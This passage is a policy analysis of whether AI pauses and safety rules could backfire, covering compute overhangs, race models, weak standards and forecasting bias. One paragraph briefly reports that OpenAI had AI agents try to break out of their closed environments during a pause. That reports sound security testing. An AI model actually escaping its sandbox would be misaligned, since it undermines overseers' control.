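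Heninger suggests three reasons why bursts are rare, though he calls them speculative. Governments seldom lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, the National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary halt on experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. A ban also dispels the excitement that attracts investors and researchers to a new technology, and researchers in particular may be slow to return. Finally, if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, a ban reduces that demand, and the input then improves more slowly.

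The first two reasons hardly apply to Amodei's waiting period. It would end automatically after a set number of days, and a wait of two or three months is unlikely to make researchers change careers. Anthropic's own delay to its next model would end less automatically, since the company will extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The National.

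### When would an overhang matter?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or developers evade it, and only if developers can then get back to roughly where they would have been without it. If the limit lasted and nobody could evade it, the stored potential for faster progress, called an overhang, would go unused. He adds that some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive, don't create an overhang at all.

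Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of progress. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at their old pace, so a one-year pause leaves them a year behind. He thinks the actual result would be somewhere in between. A paused company misses what each large training run teaches about how to do the next, along with the revenue, staff and data that better models bring in and that help it build even better ones.

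This creates a difficulty for critics who also say that pausing would cost the United States its lead. If American developers fully caught up after a pause, they would soon recover that lead. If they caught up only partly, there could be both a smaller burst and some lasting loss of lead, but the loss would shrink the more they caught up.

Whether chips would keep improving would depend partly on how long the pause lasted. Chipmakers now rely heavily on demand from AI. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, sales of computing power grew about six-fold, compared with roughly 2.5-fold a year since. If chipmakers respond to demand this strongly, a pause of several years would probably slow their progress. But a pause in frontier training would remove only part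 of the demand, because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier companies and people would keep using existing models.

A short pause would barely affect chip development, but little unused computing power would build up. Much more could build up during a long pause, but chipmakers would also have time to cut back.

Developers also need data centres to house the chips. Renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, but Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five years. If companies kept building during the pause, they could use the new capacity as soon as it ended. If they stopped, there might be better chip designs but few finished chips, and the burst would be spread over several years.

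### Better methods and finished models

Researchers could also accumulate better methods during a pause. If it banned only large training runs, they could keep testing ideas on small models and apply them all to a large one when the pause ended. New methods can speed up progress on existing chips. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models, but has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. No pause preceded that acceleration, and OpenAI did not have to wait to use the method.

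Stein-Perlman doubts that developers would discover methods faster during a pause, since they already have strong reasons to look for them. Some improvements also work only on large models, so researchers would find fewer of these during a pause. But a burst could happen without faster discovery, because methods could accumulate at the usual rate while nobody could apply them at full scale.

Estimates that multiply several kinds of improvement can be badly wrong. In an online discussion, one reader multiplied a 64-fold gain from chips by a 64-fold gain from methods and an eight-fold increase in budgets, and calculated that after a three-year pause a developer could carry out a training run with 32,000 times the effective computing power of the last one. But Epoch AI has measured chip improvement at 49% a year, which would bring a 3.3-fold gain over three years and reduce the total to about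 1,700. Without the gain from methods, computing power would rise about 26-fold (3.3 × 8). If there were no pause, three years of five-fold annual growth would raise it 125-fold.

During Amodei's waiting period, companies could keep using their chips for other research, but they could not yet use a finished model to help develop its successor. Progress might speed up when the wait ended, and the size of the speedup would depend on how much better the new model is at research than the one already in use. Gould and Bostock, who modelled the wait, think the new model would be only slightly better.

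A rule that delayed only the release of models would let developers keep learning from training them, as Stein-Perlman points out, so they would have little progress to catch up on when the delay ended. The public could still face a sudden change. If a company finished two generations of a model during the delay and then released only the second, its customers would advance two generations at once. Banks and hospitals, for instance, would have had no chance to find the first model's weaknesses.

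### Did developers catch up after the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. On 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At recent rates, the world's AI computing capacity grew by about 3% in those 11 days, and the best score on Epoch AI's index would normally have risen by about 0.4 points. Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks, a period in which the best score would normally rise by 1.6 points. Scores for individual models can be uncertain by several points, so the index is too imprecise to show whether a company has caught up after pauses this short.

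OpenAI's records could show whether it made up for lost time after its own pause by doing more training in October than it had planned before the pause, or simply moved every later run back by 11 days.

The uneven improvement in chips provides an indirect test. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then rose quickly as companies bought Blackwell chips. If a sudden improvement in chips were enough to cause a burst, AI progress should have accelerated again in 2025 as those chips came into use. Instead, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against a burst after a pause, because total sales of computing power grew fairly steadily throughout and developers never had to stop.

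### When would a burst make a pause worse than nothing?

A pause could still leave the world better off even if a later burst cancelled part of its benefit. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in month 24 without a pause, but developers stop for the first 12 months. Safety researchers then gain 12 months with today's models. If developers later make up some of the lost time, researchers lose that much time with the better models that come before the dangerous level.

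| Share of lost time made up | Dangerous level reached | Extra months with today's models | Months lost with better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 36 | 12 | 0 |
| A quarter | month 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Half | month 30 | 12 | 6 |
| All | month 24 | 12 | 12 |

AI would reach the dangerous level sooner with a pause than without one only if developers then made up more than the lost time. Stored chips could not do that alone, because developers would have had at least as many chips without the pause. Critics would need to identify something the pause added, such as a government crash programme that would not otherwise have existed.

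They could also argue that the pause does harm even though the dangerous level arrives later or at the same time. Counting only the value of safety research, this is true if

value of a month with better models ÷ value of a month with today's models > 1 ÷ share of lost time made up.

For a pause to do harm, a month with better models must be worth more than two months with today's if developers make up half of the lost time, more than four if they make up a quarter, and more than one if they make up all of it. The calculation leaves out other effects of a pause, such as the time it gives governments to prepare.

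Belrose would rate the value of better models to safety research very highly. She points to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and, in her view, achieved little. Stein-Perlman also thinks time is most valuable when AI is near the dangerous level, because researchers then have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

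However, researchers in a pause today would have far more to study than they had in 2019. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they found previously unknown flaws and that the exercise also exposed one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. This shows that a pause can produce useful safety work without more capable models, though because it was security work, it doesn't show that researchers would make similar progress on giving AI the right aims.

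The timing of the danger also matters. If AI would have reached the dangerous level in month 6 instead of month 24 without a pause, a 12-month pause would delay it by at least six months, even if developers made up all the lost ground the day the pause ended. If AI had begun to improve itself and would have passed through the last stages before that level in a few weeks anyway, researchers would have had only those weeks to work with the models from those stages, so a burst could not take away more time than that.

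## When do models of an AI race predict that regulation makes racing worse?

A rule could also backfire if it led rival developers to cut back on safety to move faster. Because no law has yet slowed a frontier developer, researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which developers choose between speed and safety. A model can show that a rule would backfire under certain assumptions and which of those assumptions the result depends on, but not how often they hold in real life.

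### A rule that binds one of two developers

Suppose developers A and B both want to be first to build some AI system. Each can work carefully or cut corners on safety. Winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. Cutting corners improves a developer's chance of winning, but the developer expects to lose an average of 20 points from accidents. A rule then forces A to be careful and leaves B free to choose.

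The numbers in both tables are only illustrative. Here A starts well ahead.

| A starts well ahead | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts corners | B wins 10% of the time; A gets 70, B gets 10 | B wins 20% of the time; A gets 60, B gets 0 |
| A is careful | B wins 35% of the time; A gets 65, B gets 35 | B wins 70% of the time; A gets 30, B gets 50 |

Without the rule, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. B is then better off being careful, because it would probably lose anyway and cutting corners would hurt it more than help. With the rule, A is careful (the bottom row), and B cuts corners to take the lead because that gets it 50 points, while being careful gets it only 35.

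Now suppose B is the stronger developer.

| B is stronger | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts corners | B wins 35% of the time; A gets 45, B gets 35 | B wins 60% of the time; A gets 20, B gets 40 |
| A is careful | B wins 75% of the time; A gets 25, B gets 75 | B wins 85% of the time; A gets 15, B gets 65 |

Without the rule, both developers cut corners. With it, B eases off, because it will probably win anyway and shortcuts would add little.

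The rule improves B's chance of winning in both examples, so that can't explain why B reacts differently. The result depends on how much shortcuts add to B's chance. B cuts corners if

extra chance of winning × value of winning > expected cost of accidents,

which here means that shortcuts must add more than 20 percentage points. When A starts well ahead, the rule raises the extra chance from 10 points to 35. When B is stronger, the rule lowers it from 25 points to 10. A critic who shows that a rule would bring a rival closer to winning has therefore not yet shown that the rival would race. And if winning were worth more than 200 points, B would cut corners in both examples with or without the rule, so the rule could not be what made it race.

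Even when A starts well ahead, one developer cuts corners with or without the rule. The rule only changes which developer does so, from A to B. That makes the world more dangerous only if B's shortcuts are riskier than A's were, or if B's accidents would do more damage.

A rule that bound both developers would make both careful. When B is stronger, each would get more points than with no rule (25 instead of 20 for A, and 75 instead of 40 for B). When A starts well ahead, B would gain but A would get 65 points instead of 70, so A might oppose even a rule that applied to both.

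### Close races and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

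If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as will keep the second team from trying to overtake it. In the model this comes to

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If a rule halved the lead to 0.3, the chance would rise to 70%. With enmity of 0.3 the leader would be completely safe before and after the rule. This supports critics who warn against slowing only the leader, provided that the rivals fear each other's success. But the formula assumes that the leader chooses its own level of safety. A rule that required thorough testing would take away part of that choice, and the leader might then lose the race instead of cutting its precautions.

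Many AI rules also require companies to disclose what their models can do. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The range of capability is how far apart the teams' abilities can be. When it is large, skill matters more than shortcuts.

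| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk in this model is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but frontier developers know a lot about their own systems, so the last two columns are more relevant to them. If teams already know their own capability, publishing it raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, whereas if everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind.

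Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology and concluded that public information is generally less risky than private information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory, as when shortcuts add a lot to B's chance of winning in the example of A and B. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk. This is a reason to expect some disclosure rules to calm a race, at least where rivals overestimate each other.

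In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), slowing the leader until the laggard catches up can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the enmity between them and how far behind the laggard is. In their model, two states are learning about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy what it has and risk a disaster that harms both, or wait until it understands the technology better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys despite the risk while it is behind, and the risk falls when it catches up.

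For a bitter and capable rival, this is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies. The models differ in who takes the risk. In the earlier model, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead, which it most needs to do when the second team is close. In the later model, the laggard can deploy a dangerous system itself, and it has most reason to when it might otherwise lose. Someone who predicts that a rule would make racing worse by closing a gap needs to say which of these would happen.

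Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. Both states use the most powerful version available if it carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, only the leader uses it, and above 20%, neither does. Cutting that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using a version they had avoided. A much larger cut would lower the overall risk. A rule that makes AI only somewhat safer could therefore backfire even if it didn't slow anyone down.

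Sharing knowledge might reduce the incentive to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

### Three zones of risk

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked when an AI race needs regulation. In their model, developers take many steps towards supremacy in a field of AI. Each step brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned.

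In the model, some developers always act safely, some always act unsafely, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. A computer simulation pairs up developers from a population of 100. They don't plan ahead, but they tend to copy whoever has earned more, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefit from each step. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones share it too, but they finish *s* times as fast and each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. For every 1 that a safe developer earns in a given time, an unsafe one therefore earns *s*(1 − *p*). Safety is better for the developers as a group when this is less than 1, or

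*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which is twice a half share. Against one safe and one unsafe rival, it earns 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), or 3*s*(1 − *p*). A safe developer earns 1 against the safe rival and almost nothing against the unsafe one. Safe development therefore spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these two conditions create three zones.

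| Chance of losing everything | Best for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | Would requiring safety help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignore safety | No, it would cost them benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Follow precautions | Ignore safety | Yes |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Follow precautions | No, they do so anyway |

When more than two developers compete in each race, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them ignores safety and wins.

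In a very long race, developers care more about the benefit from each step than about the distant prize. Developers in the middle zone are then too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage them to take risks.

In this model, regulation does harm through lost benefits, which supports the objection that a safety rule can be wasteful when the risk is low. The model doesn't support the claim that a rule would provoke racing, because no developer in it responds to a rule by racing harder.

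Even that conclusion depends on whose losses count. If *p*, the chance of disaster from ignoring safety, is 30%, each developer that ignores safety earns an average of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 for every 1 it would earn safely. The group earns 5% more on average, but each developer has a 30% chance of losing everything. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which a disaster harms other developers in the race, but their model leaves out harm to the public. If each disaster caused outsiders losses equal to even a fifth of what a safe developer earns, ignoring safety would no longer be better overall.

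### Punishments, rewards and well-connected developers

In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and the same two colleagues asked what happens if developers police each other. In their model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, it gives up some of its own speed.

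Punishment usually works better in the middle zone, where developers ignore safety although precautions would serve them better. But in the low-risk zone, punishment that does little harm to the punisher and slows rivals a lot also suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group. Rewards don't have this side effect. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so few keep giving them. Where the risk is low, unsafe developers then outcompete safe ones, as they would have without rewards.

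Large enough rewards can still make a big difference in the middle zone. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and a reward raises another developer's speed by 3 but lowers the giver's by 1.5. Safe developers that reward each other then outcompete unsafe ones once *p* exceeds about 44%, compared with 78% if they don't. But each of them would then move at a speed of 2.5, faster than an unsafe developer, and it is hard to think of a real reward that large.

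Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high. In their model, competitors slow their own AI development when they sanction each other, which a government fining companies would not have to do. Their result is a reason to worry about penalties for harmless activities, but it doesn't show that a legal penalty would have the same effect.

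In both of these models, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gave some developers many more connections than others, as in real industries where a few companies compete in many markets. Safe behaviour became more common in short races, and the zone that needs regulation shrank but did not disappear. Networks in which every developer had the same number of connections made little difference.

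The effect depends on how the model measures success. The main version uses a developer's total earnings from all its races, so a well-connected developer earns a lot and others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the benefit almost vanished. We would need evidence from real companies to know whether a small company would copy a large one's safety practices because the large one is rich.

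If developers follow the example of cautious rivals, a law like Amodei's, which binds only a few leading companies, could make the others safer too. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of the best-connected developers in their model permanently safe, many others also became safe under the conditions where regulation is needed. The effect is the opposite in the race between A and B when A starts well ahead, because B sees A's caution as an opportunity rather than an example.

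### A weak standard in the wrong place

A safety rule can also reduce safety when nobody is racing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a generalist that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. Each pays to improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The specialist starts from the generalist's level of safety and can only add to it.

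In their main example, each unit of safety or performance brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company's cost is the square of what it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the final product has 0.5. If a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished product and holds only the specialist responsible for meeting it, the example gives these results.

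| Minimum for the specialist | Safety added by the generalist | Safety added by the specialist | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A legal minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though both companies obey the law. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops paying for safety. It loses a little revenue because the product is less safe, but it saves more in costs. The specialist could go beyond 0.4, but the next improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

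With a minimum of 0.6, the generalist still contributes nothing, but the product is safer than it would have been without the law. Laufer and colleagues found that a standard backfires only when it is no higher than the level companies would have reached anyway. They proved that a standard that backfires always exists when costs have this general form and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. A low minimum, set to avoid burdening anyone, may therefore do more harm than a demanding one, as long as the specialist doesn't give up on the product.

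A standard for both companies can do better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Each company had been investing too little because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half of the revenue. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its part. Low standards can still backfire when they apply to both companies. With minimums of 0.1 for the generalist and 0.45 for the specialist, the product's safety ends up at 0.45, below the 0.5 it would reach without regulation.

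In this model, a standard that applies only to the generalist never backfires. Most of the duties in Amodei's outline would fall on companies that build general models, where the risk of backfiring is lower. But the model has no competing generalists, so it can't show whether such a rule would make one of them race.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race like the one in *To regulate or not*. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Each unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

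The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, with odds almost twice as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, and those who were behind tended to take more risks. This evidence is weaker, because in one version of the analysis the effect of being ahead could easily have been due to chance.

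The experiment randomly varied only the maximum risk between groups. Players' positions depended partly on their own earlier choices, and unsafe choices moved them ahead, so the experiment cannot fully support the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. In the model that best fitted the results, success only slightly influences which strategies people copy, whereas the stronger conclusions of such models depend on successful strategies spreading.

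If these patterns were causal and applied to companies, they would be evidence against the critics' prediction. A rule that made a leader more careful would give its rival fewer unsafe moves to respond to, and a rule that slowed the leader would leave the rival less far behind. Either effect should make the rival act more safely. But the experiment did not test a rule that bound only one player, which would be a simple variation to add.

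### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the most important numbers in these models for real frontier developers. In *To regulate or not*, for example, the conditions under which requiring safety helps depend heavily on how much faster a developer moves when it ignores precautions.

| Speed without precautions | Zone in which requiring safety helps |
|---|---|
| 1.01 times as fast | *p* from 1% to 67% |
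| 1.5 times as fast | *p* from 33% to 78% |
| 2.5 times as fast | *p* from 60% to 87% |

If the chance of losing everything is 50%, a safety rule is useful at a speed of 1.5 and harmful at 2.5. A rule requiring tests that use 1% of a company's computing power would fall near the top row, where a rule helps over most of the range. A rule requiring a long waiting period might fall much lower. The top row also depends on the assumption that a developer who finishes even slightly sooner takes the entire prize. If a rival who finished a week later could still sell its product, developers would have much less reason to ignore safety for such a small gain in speed.

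These models also keep the number of developers fixed, so they leave out one effect of real rules, which can drive companies out or encourage new ones. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if everyone's capability is public and both enmity and the range of capability are set to 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. A rule that led small developers to leave or merge could therefore reduce the risk, even if it made the remaining developers somewhat less careful. The risk could increase if a rule pushed engineers to found new companies abroad.

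Finally, no developer or state in these models has to work out whether a rival's restraint is real, though some don't know how capable their rivals are. Chinese commentators suspected that American talk of slowing down was a tactic. A government that shared this suspicion might respond to an American rule differently than it would to restraint it believed was real.

In the example of A and B, suppose B is unsure whether A obeys the rule or secretly keeps cutting corners. When B is stronger, it eases off only if it thinks the chance that A obeys is more than one in three. When A starts well ahead, B cuts corners only if it thinks that chance is more than two in five. Outside evaluators who could prove that A was obeying would therefore lead a stronger B to ease off, but they could also lead a weaker B to cut corners by showing that it had a chance to take the lead.

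## Can the effect of a rule be predicted before it is passed?

Legislators vote on a rule before anyone can measure its effects. They can use models of an AI race to see which assumptions matter, but they also want to know how likely a harm is. To estimate this, they can ask forecasters or look at how predictions about earlier rules turned out.

### Why a correct forecast can mislead

People often ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely a race would be if a pause law passed. Even a perfectly accurate answer may give no information about the law's effect.

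Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI incident. An incident raises the chance of a pause law from 20% to 80%, because voters demand action. It also raises the chance of a race from 20% to 60%, because it shows governments how powerful AI has become. The law itself has no effect on racing. These are the results in 100 possible futures.

| | Law passes | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 40 futures, 24 with a race | 10 futures, 6 with a race |
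| No incident | 10 futures, 2 with a race | 40 futures, 8 with a race |
| Total | 50 futures, 26 with a race (52%) | 50 futures, 14 with a race (28%) |

Forecasters who knew all this would correctly give a race a 52% chance with the law and a 28% chance without it:

with the law: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.52

without it: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.28

The first number in each bracket is the chance that an incident has, or has not, happened, given what legislators did. In each row of the table, a race is equally likely with and without the law. If legislators had decided by coin toss, the chance of a race would be 40% whether or not the law passed. The gap of 24 percentage points exists only because the law tends to pass in futures where a race is already likely.

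The same gap can make a helpful law look harmful. If the law cut the chance of a race by 10 points in every future, forecasters would put the chance of a race at 42% with the law and still at 28% without it. The reverse mistake can help supporters. Rivals who already trust each other are more likely to sign a treaty, so a race will seem unlikely if they sign, even if the treaty does nothing.

Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example from a forecasting site in 2022. Users put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. They may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to air combat and escalation. But a declaration would also have been a sign that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps. Similarly, a strict AI law might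 be a sign that a government had seen something alarming.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional policy forecasts to identify the most promising policies for global problems, according to its *About FRI*. In much of its work on AI so far, it has studied what would happen if AI itself changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year by 2030. If AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by then, the experts expected about 4%. The 1.5-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of better AI, because futures with such capable AI probably also have more spending on data centres,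 for example, which adds to growth whether or not the AI proves useful.

In a pilot survey with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, what would happen after several hypothetical events. METR wanted to learn what it would mean if AI began to automate AI research. With so few respondents, one or two people changing their answers can move the median noticeably.

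The Forecasting Research Institute also experimented in 2022 and 2023 with trees of conditional questions about AI, and analysed how useful each answer would be to know. This helps identify warning signs, but a policy that removes a warning sign may not prevent the harm it signals. In the pause law example, forecasters who learned that the law had passed would raise their estimate of the chance of a race from 40% to 52%, even though blocking the law would prevent no races.

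### Can forecasters remove the bias?

A decision market takes bets on an outcome under each possible decision and refunds the bets on decisions that aren't made. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that governments use such markets to choose policies, an idea he calls futarchy. He and Dynomight agree that the prices can be biased, but disagree about how serious the problem is.

Some remedies come from ordinary statistics. One is to ask forecasters about a law passed next month and a race two years later, so that the race can't have caused the law, though an incident could still have caused both. Another is to ask for separate forecasts for futures with and without an incident. This would remove the false effect in the example because the chances within each row are equal. But forecasters would have to do this for everything that influences both the law and racing, and avoid doing it for anything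 the law itself changes. Dynomight doubts that people can usually manage this.

Asking for forecasts just before the vote could also avoid the bias. The economist Hanson explains in *Decision Selection Bias* that the bias arises only when the people deciding know something that market prices don't reflect. Just before the vote, forecasters would already know whether an incident had happened. Depending on whether it had, they would put the chance of a race at either 60% or 20%, and the figure would be the same with or without the law. Legislators might still have had a secret briefing, so Hanson would also let people with inside information trade, and he would clearly announce when the decision will be made.

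Random decisions are the most reliable remedy. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides whether the law passes. Otherwise, the organisers refund all bets and the government decides as it likes. Few legislatures would let a coin toss decide whether to pass a pause law. Hanson's less drastic version is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the example, the chance of a race after such a rejection would be 52%, the same as when the law takes effect, so forecasters would see that the law made no difference. The market would have to price random rejections separately from ordinary defeats, because a race is much less likely after an ordinary defeat.

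Close votes can roughly substitute for a lottery, and Hanson has suggested bets that count only if a vote is nearly tied. Dynomight objects that a narrow result can itself have effects. For instance, a company might ignore an AI law that passed by one vote if it expected the next legislature to repeal it.

Letting the market make the decision does not by itself solve the problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines a market that chooses between two coins and pays traders $1 if the chosen coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for a bet on B, because they win if B turns out to always land heads, and if it turns out to always land tails, the market picks A and refunds them.

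*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts that when Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders did bid B far above A. Bailey revealed B's true nature a day before the close, and the final prices were accurate. Hanson concludes that markets should avoid setting prices while important information is still due before the decision. If nobody knows when the information will come, the market can offer "wait" as one of the options each time. This seems workable for a company that can decide on any day. It is harder for an AI law, because lobbyists, experts and incidents supply new information until the final vote, and forecasts made months earlier would favour untested laws for the same reason traders favoured coin B.

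Dynomight thinks the forecasts have some value and would treat them like any other observational statistics. People who commission forecasts about AI laws can also ask how likely an incident is with and without the law. In the example, forecasters would answer 80% and 20%, showing that the two groups of futures are not comparable.

The forecasts of Amodei's waiting period avoid this bias because the modellers ran the same simulation with and without the wait and changed nothing else. The forecasts could still be wrong if the simulation misrepresents how AI research works.

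### What could a war game show?

In a war game, people play companies and governments and respond to each other's moves. A game could reveal a reaction to an AI law that nobody had considered, such as a company selling its most advanced project to a foreign partner. But its results, like those of a formal race model, depend on what the designers assume about the value of winning and the danger of going too fast.

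To estimate the effect of a law, the organisers would have to run the game many times and decide at random which groups play under the law. Suppose 12 of 20 games with the law end in a race, compared with 8 of 20 without it. The law seems to raise the chance of a race by 20 percentage points, but with so few games the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 50. Even after 1,000 games, the organisers would know only how these players behaved in this game. Officials who risk nothing by losing may be more or less willing to race than they would be in office.

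A single game that ends in a race is therefore useful for illustrating how a law could go wrong, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that would happen.

### How accurate have cost estimates been?

American regulators have estimated the costs of major rules in advance for decades, and economists have later checked some of those estimates. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared estimates for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with what the rules later cost. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reported a newer set of comparisons. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarised ten earlier reviews, including one by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. All three generally counted an estimate as about right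 if it was within 25% of the later figure.

| Review | Rules compared | Estimate too high | Estimate too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget (2005) | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In these reviews, regulators overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. The Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and five of the six overestimates in Morgenstern's set concern efficiency standards for household appliances.

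The overestimates also don't mean that rules achieved more per dollar than expected. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per factory or per unit of output for federal environmental and workplace rules were too high about as often as too low. The totals were too high largely because the rules achieved less than regulators had predicted, partly because some firms didn't comply. If a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each and only 50 do so, the cost is half the estimate, but so is the reduction in pollution. Morgenstern likewise found that regulators had overestimated the benefits in 10 of 18 comparisons and underestimated them in 6.

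Simpson warns that a regulator can overestimate the costs of most rules without being biased. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The expected cost is $100 million, so an unbiased estimate will be too high four times out of five. Simpson tested for bias in 18 cases where he had usable figures and found none, though 18 cases are too few to rule it out. He was more troubled by how inaccurate the estimates were.

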